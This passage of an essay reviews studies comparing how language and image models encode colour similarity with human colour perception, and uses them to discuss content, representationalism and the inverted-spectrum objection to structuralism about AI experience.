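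The choice between *dog* and *what people label a dog* is easier to investigate. Researchers could look for animals that people regularly mislabel, then intervene on the states these animals produce in the model to see whether its performance depends on matching the species or the labels. What counts as success would still depend on what the model had learned to do.

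## What does the case of colour show about content and experience?

What a thing is and what people call it are harder to separate for colours than for dogs, because philosophers disagree about what would make a colour label wrong. Some think colours are physical properties of surfaces. Others, following Locke, think colours depend on perceivers, so that a tomato is red because it looks red in daylight to people with normal colour vision.

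Colour is a useful test case because psychologists have measured its similarity structure in unusual detail. CIELAB, a standard colour space, describes each colour by its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Equal distances in this space correspond roughly to equal perceived differences, so researchers can compare a model's arrangement of colours with a human one as well as with another model's.

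If the two match, the model's arrangement could follow reflectance, the human response to colour, or habits of speech. Reflectance is the share of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. The human eye reduces all wavelengths to the responses of three kinds of cone cell, so two surfaces with very different reflectances can look the same in daylight. A structure that followed reflectance would keep such surfaces apart, while one that followed human response would put them together. As for habits of speech, English speakers call a pale yellow wine "white", and Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, although speakers of both languages have the same kind of eyes.

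### Colour in text and in pictures

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text. They took the 18 words that 51 Americans had used most often to name 330 colour samples, and placed each word in CIELAB at the average position of the samples given that name. They then used RSA to compare the similarities between these positions with the similarities between the models' vectors for the words.

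The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. In the best layers it reached 0.26 for BERT, 0.33 for RoBERTa and 0.25 for ELECTRA, and it was no longer significant when they shuffled the colours. The agreement was coarse. BERT's vector for "violet" was close to those for "purple", "lavender" and "pink", as in CIELAB, but the order within such groups did not consistently match. Larger versions of BERT agreed better with CIELAB, with a tau of 0.08 for the smallest and 0.24 for the largest.

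Much of this structure is available from simple co-occurrence. Counts of the words that appear within three words of each colour term gave a tau of 0.17, and fastText, an older set of fixed word vectors, gave 0.23. The vectors also seem to follow how people speak, even where that departs from how things look. Colour terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", agreed less well with CIELAB, while those that more often describe nouns agreed better.

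Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the vectors to CIELAB. It accounted for roughly 70 to 78 percentage points more of the variation than a map fitted to shuffled colours, even when the vectors were simple word counts. This is weaker evidence about the models than it may seem, because the vector for each colour sample was a mixture of the vectors for its names, weighted by how many people had used each name. Samples that look alike have similar mixtures of names, so even random vectors for the 18 words might have done well.

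Huh and colleagues looked for the same structure in pictures. They took 300,000 pairs of pixels, each pair no more than four pixels apart, from a collection of small photographs and calculated how much more often than chance each pair of colours occurred together. They then arranged the colours in three dimensions so that colours that often occurred together were close. The result looked much like CIELAB, as did the arrangements of 20 colour words they obtained from two language models. They compared the arrangements with CIELAB by eye, after rotating, scaling and, where it helped, mirroring each one to fit.

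The pixel result is the best evidence here that the colour structure has a source outside language. Neighbouring pixels often show the same surface, and shading changes its colour only gradually, so similar colours occur together whatever anyone calls them. But cameras record colour as three numbers chosen to suit human eyes, which removes most of the differences in reflectance that people cannot see. We therefore can't tell from the pictures whether the structure follows reflectance itself or reflectance as human vision groups it. Philosophers who identify colours with reflectances can accept this, since many already identify red with a broad class of reflectances that look alike to us. Their opponents can reply that these reflectances form a class only because human vision groups them together. The match with CIELAB is compatible with both views.

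### Newer language models

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested six models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The models processed people's descriptions of colours in several languages, from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night". The study used CKA to compare the models' arrangements of the colours with CIELAB.

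On samples of 122 everyday English descriptions, the score peaked at 0.20 to 0.26, usually in the first few layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 in the last layer. The larger Gemma model peaked no higher than the smaller one. Agreement between languages was stronger. When speakers of different languages described the same colours, the CKA between their descriptions averaged 0.56 to 0.71 at the input and 0.29 to 0.56 at the output, depending on the model. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models share a structure that comes from how languages name colours, not from how people perceive them.

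The results support this only in part. Descriptions that contained a basic colour word reached peak scores of 0.31 to 0.41, while the others reached no more than 0.10. One of the others was "shark skin", which a language model may reasonably place near sharks and not near grey. A low score for a whole description therefore doesn't show that the model has no perceptual structure for colour. A linear probe on one of Mistral's early layers distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Agreement between languages is also hard to interpret, because speakers of all these languages have the same kind of colour vision. Some of the agreement in the earliest layers may come from similar spellings.

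### Asking language models about colours

Other researchers have compared language models' answers instead of their vectors. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for colours and 0.92 for pitch. The highest correlation for any model was only 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of musical instruments.

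The 14 colours in this test were lights with wavelengths from 434 to 674 nanometres. Ordered by wavelength, they form a line from violet to red. People judge violet and red to be fairly similar, which bends the line into a colour wheel, and GPT-4's ratings also produced a wheel. This favours the view that the ratings reflect human responses to colour rather than a physical scale. However, the prompts gave the colours as hex codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen. Converting a wavelength into such a code relies on facts about human vision, so part of the wheel may come from the codes. The human ratings also came from a classic study that may have been in the models' training data.

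Language made a difference in a second experiment, in which people and models chose one of 15 names for each of 330 colours. When GPT-4 received the prompts in Russian, it separated light blue from dark blue roughly as Russian speakers do. The hex codes were the same in both languages, so the difference must come from the language. But this was a naming task, and names depend on language for people too. Testing whether language also shapes the similarity structure would require similarity ratings in both languages.

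Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, set a stricter test with 93 colours. They had ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red–green colour blindness, and collected ratings of the same pairs from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They then tried to match the colours in two sets of ratings without using any labels, by minimising

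$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\, \Gamma_{ik}\, \Gamma_{jl}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the difference between colours $i$ and $j$ in one set of ratings, $D'_{kl}$ is the difference between colours $k$ and $l$ in the other, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight given to matching $i$ with $k$. Suppose people rate two colours as 0.2 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching them with two colours that GPT-4 rates as 0.7 apart adds a penalty proportional to 0.5², or 0.25. Matching them with two colours that GPT-4 also rates as 0.2 apart adds no penalty.

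| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB (amounts of red, green and blue) | 0.60 | 5.4% |

The chance level is about 1 per cent, so GPT-4's ratings share far more detail with people's than the correlations suggest. GPT-4's ratings also can't simply be distances between the hex codes, because RGB distances matched them so poorly. CIELAB may have done badly partly because its distances keep growing. People and GPT-4 both gave ratings from 0 to 7, so beyond some point all pairs count as "very different". Abdou and colleagues had transformed CIELAB distances to allow for this, but Kawakita and colleagues did not.

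This is the most detailed match between a language model and human colour judgements, and it favours human response over reflectance and simple distances on a screen. It is weaker evidence about what GPT-4's internal states represent, because Kawakita and colleagues had no access to its vectors, and GPT-4 may have learned what people tend to say about such pairs. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but Marjieh and colleagues found that its advantage over earlier models was no larger for colour than for pitch, which suggests that the advantage came from better training on text.

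*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compares four GPT models with people on a related task, rating how strongly words are connected with each sense. Larger models came closer to human ratings, but even the best model differed from people more than people differed from one another.

### Image models and colour categories

If the structure came only from speech, models trained on pictures without any words should not have it. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, tested eleven image models against colour categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. The categories overlap, so one shade can be partly red and partly dark red. Igali and Shamoi measured how well each model's similarities matched those between the categories, then removed the part of the match that CIELAB distances could explain.

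Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of pictures, had the best match. Their correlation was about 0.67 before the correction and 0.46 after it, compared with at most 0.58 and 0.28 for the other models. Some of those models had learned from captions, so words in training are neither necessary for this structure nor a reliable way to improve it. However, the survey's categories are defined by hue, saturation and intensity, which are calculated directly from the red, green and blue (RGB) pixel values that a masked autoencoder learns to reproduce. Correcting for CIELAB does not remove similarity in RGB, so the remaining match may have little to do with human categories.

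The ranking also depends on which human data the networks are compared with. Igali and Shamoi describe a study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi in which CLIP, which learns from captions, came closest of sixteen networks to people's similarity judgements.

The way people talk about colour had a clearer effect on how models encoded ordinary photographs. Models trained with captions encoded the colour of the main object more accurately than that of the background, by 12 to 14 percentage points, while masked autoencoders encoded both about equally well. A caption is more likely to mention a red car than the grey road behind it. Captions therefore seem to affect which colours in an image a model encodes best, even if they are not the source of the similarities between colours.

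### What people born blind know about colour

People blind from birth must learn about colour mainly from what others say. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that their knowledge goes beyond isolated facts. For example, they understand why two bananas are likely to be the same colour (National Eye Institute, *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge*, 2021). They also share some associations with sighted people that nobody is likely to have taught them directly. According to Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, people blind from an early age think of red as heavier than yellow,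 though less strongly than sighted people do.

Blind people's knowledge of colour has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to group them.

Speech therefore carries a good deal of the similarity structure of human colour perception, and a language model could learn it from speech as blind people do. Because sighted people's responses to colour shape how they talk, it is hard to tell whether the models follow those responses or habits of speech. Blind people also show that someone can know this structure without having seen any colours. When a blind person says that ripe tomatoes are red, we normally take the statement to be about the same colour that sighted people see. If so, a statement can have the content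 *red* even if the speaker has never experienced red.

### From content to what an experience is like

Phenomenal character is what an experience is like for the person who has it, such as the way a ripe tomato looks. The colour studies compare a model's vectors or answers with human judgements. A system could match those judgements whether or not it experiences anything, so none of the studies tests whether a model has experience.

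Representationalism about phenomenal character is the view that what an experience represents fixes what it is like to have it. It implies that two experiences with the same content feel the same to the people who have them. One reason to accept it is that when we try to attend to our experience of a tomato, we seem to find only the tomato's redness and shape.

A theory this simple has trouble with thoughts and sentences. A blind person's thought that tomatoes are red represents red, and so does the printed word "red", but neither involves an experience of red. Most representationalists therefore add conditions on how a state represents its content and how the system uses it. Michael Tye requires that the content be ready to influence beliefs and desires. He also requires that it not depend on concepts, so that a person can experience a shade they have no concept for. Dretske requires that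 the state belong to a sensory system that evolved to provide information.

Suppose a model has a state with the determinate content *red*. A representationalist could say that if the state were an experience, it would be an experience of red, not green. Whether it is an experience at all depends on the further conditions. A language model's state for the word "red" seems to fail Tye's first condition, and neither language nor image models have senses that evolved. Someone who replaces these conditions with others may reach a different conclusion, but measuring the similarity structure more precisely would not help them reach it.

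Representationalism is even less informative about a model whose states lack determinate content. If nothing settles whether a state represents a kind of surface, a human response or what people call "red", its content cannot fix what being in that state would be like. The reverse argument, that an experience has a definite character and so must have definite content, works only for systems that we already know to have experiences.

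Ned Block's thought experiment about Inverted Earth challenges the link between content and character. On this planet, everything has the opposite of its colour on Earth, and people also reverse their colour words, so the sky is yellow but they call it "blue". A traveller from Earth arrives wearing lenses that reverse the colours again, and notices no difference. After many years, the yellow sky has regularly caused the traveller's experiences of the sky, so causal theories of content suggest that these experiences come to represent yellow. Yet the sky still seems to look as it always did. Representationalists can reply that content depends on evolutionary history, which has not changed, or that the experience has changed without the traveller noticing. Both replies make the character of an experience depend on more than its present place in a similarity structure.

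### Structuralism and swapped colours

Structuralism about experience, by contrast, holds that the relations of similarity and difference among experiences fix what each one is like. On this view, an experience of red is whichever experience is fairly similar to that of orange, very different from that of green, and so on.

The best-known objection to structuralism is the inverted spectrum. If red, yellow, green and blue were evenly spaced around a circle, swapping red and green would preserve every similarity between colours, as with the symmetrical square of animals and vehicles. Two people whose experiences of red and green were swapped would use colour words in the same way and give the same similarity ratings, but it seems that tomatoes would look different to each of them. Structuralism implies that tomatoes would look the same to both.

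Real colour space is less symmetrical. In CIELAB, the strongest red on a standard screen is about 114 units from the strongest yellow, while the strongest green is only about 66 units from that yellow. Someone whose experiences of red and green were swapped, but whose experience of yellow was normal, should judge red to be closer to yellow than green is, and we could discover this by asking them. CIELAB is only a rough guide to such large differences, but swapping yellow and blue would also disturb judgements of lightness, because the strongest yellow is very light and the strongest blue is dark.

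The results of Kawakita and colleagues give the best evidence here against swaps that go unnoticed. If human colour judgements were highly symmetrical, the method could have matched reds with greens as easily as with reds. Instead, when it compared typical human ratings with GPT-4's, the best match it found paired 85 of the 93 colours with themselves. This counts against large-scale swaps within our own range of colours, but it doesn't rule out swaps between a few very similar shades, or a different family of experiences, unlike any of ours, with the same uneven pattern of similarities. A structuralist would deny that such a family could be different from ours, and ratings can't settle that dispute.

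The method can also reveal differences between people. When Kawakita and colleagues matched people with typical colour vision to people with red–green colour blindness, only 7.5 per cent of the colours matched, despite a correlation of 0.57. Because both groups have colour experiences, a structuralist can conclude that they experience colours differently. This reasoning does not extend to GPT-4. Its ratings match those of people with typical vision much better than the ratings of colour-blind people do, but a spreadsheet of the typical ratings would match them perfectly. Structuralists therefore need a separate account of which systems have experiences before they can use similarity structure to infer what those experiences are like.
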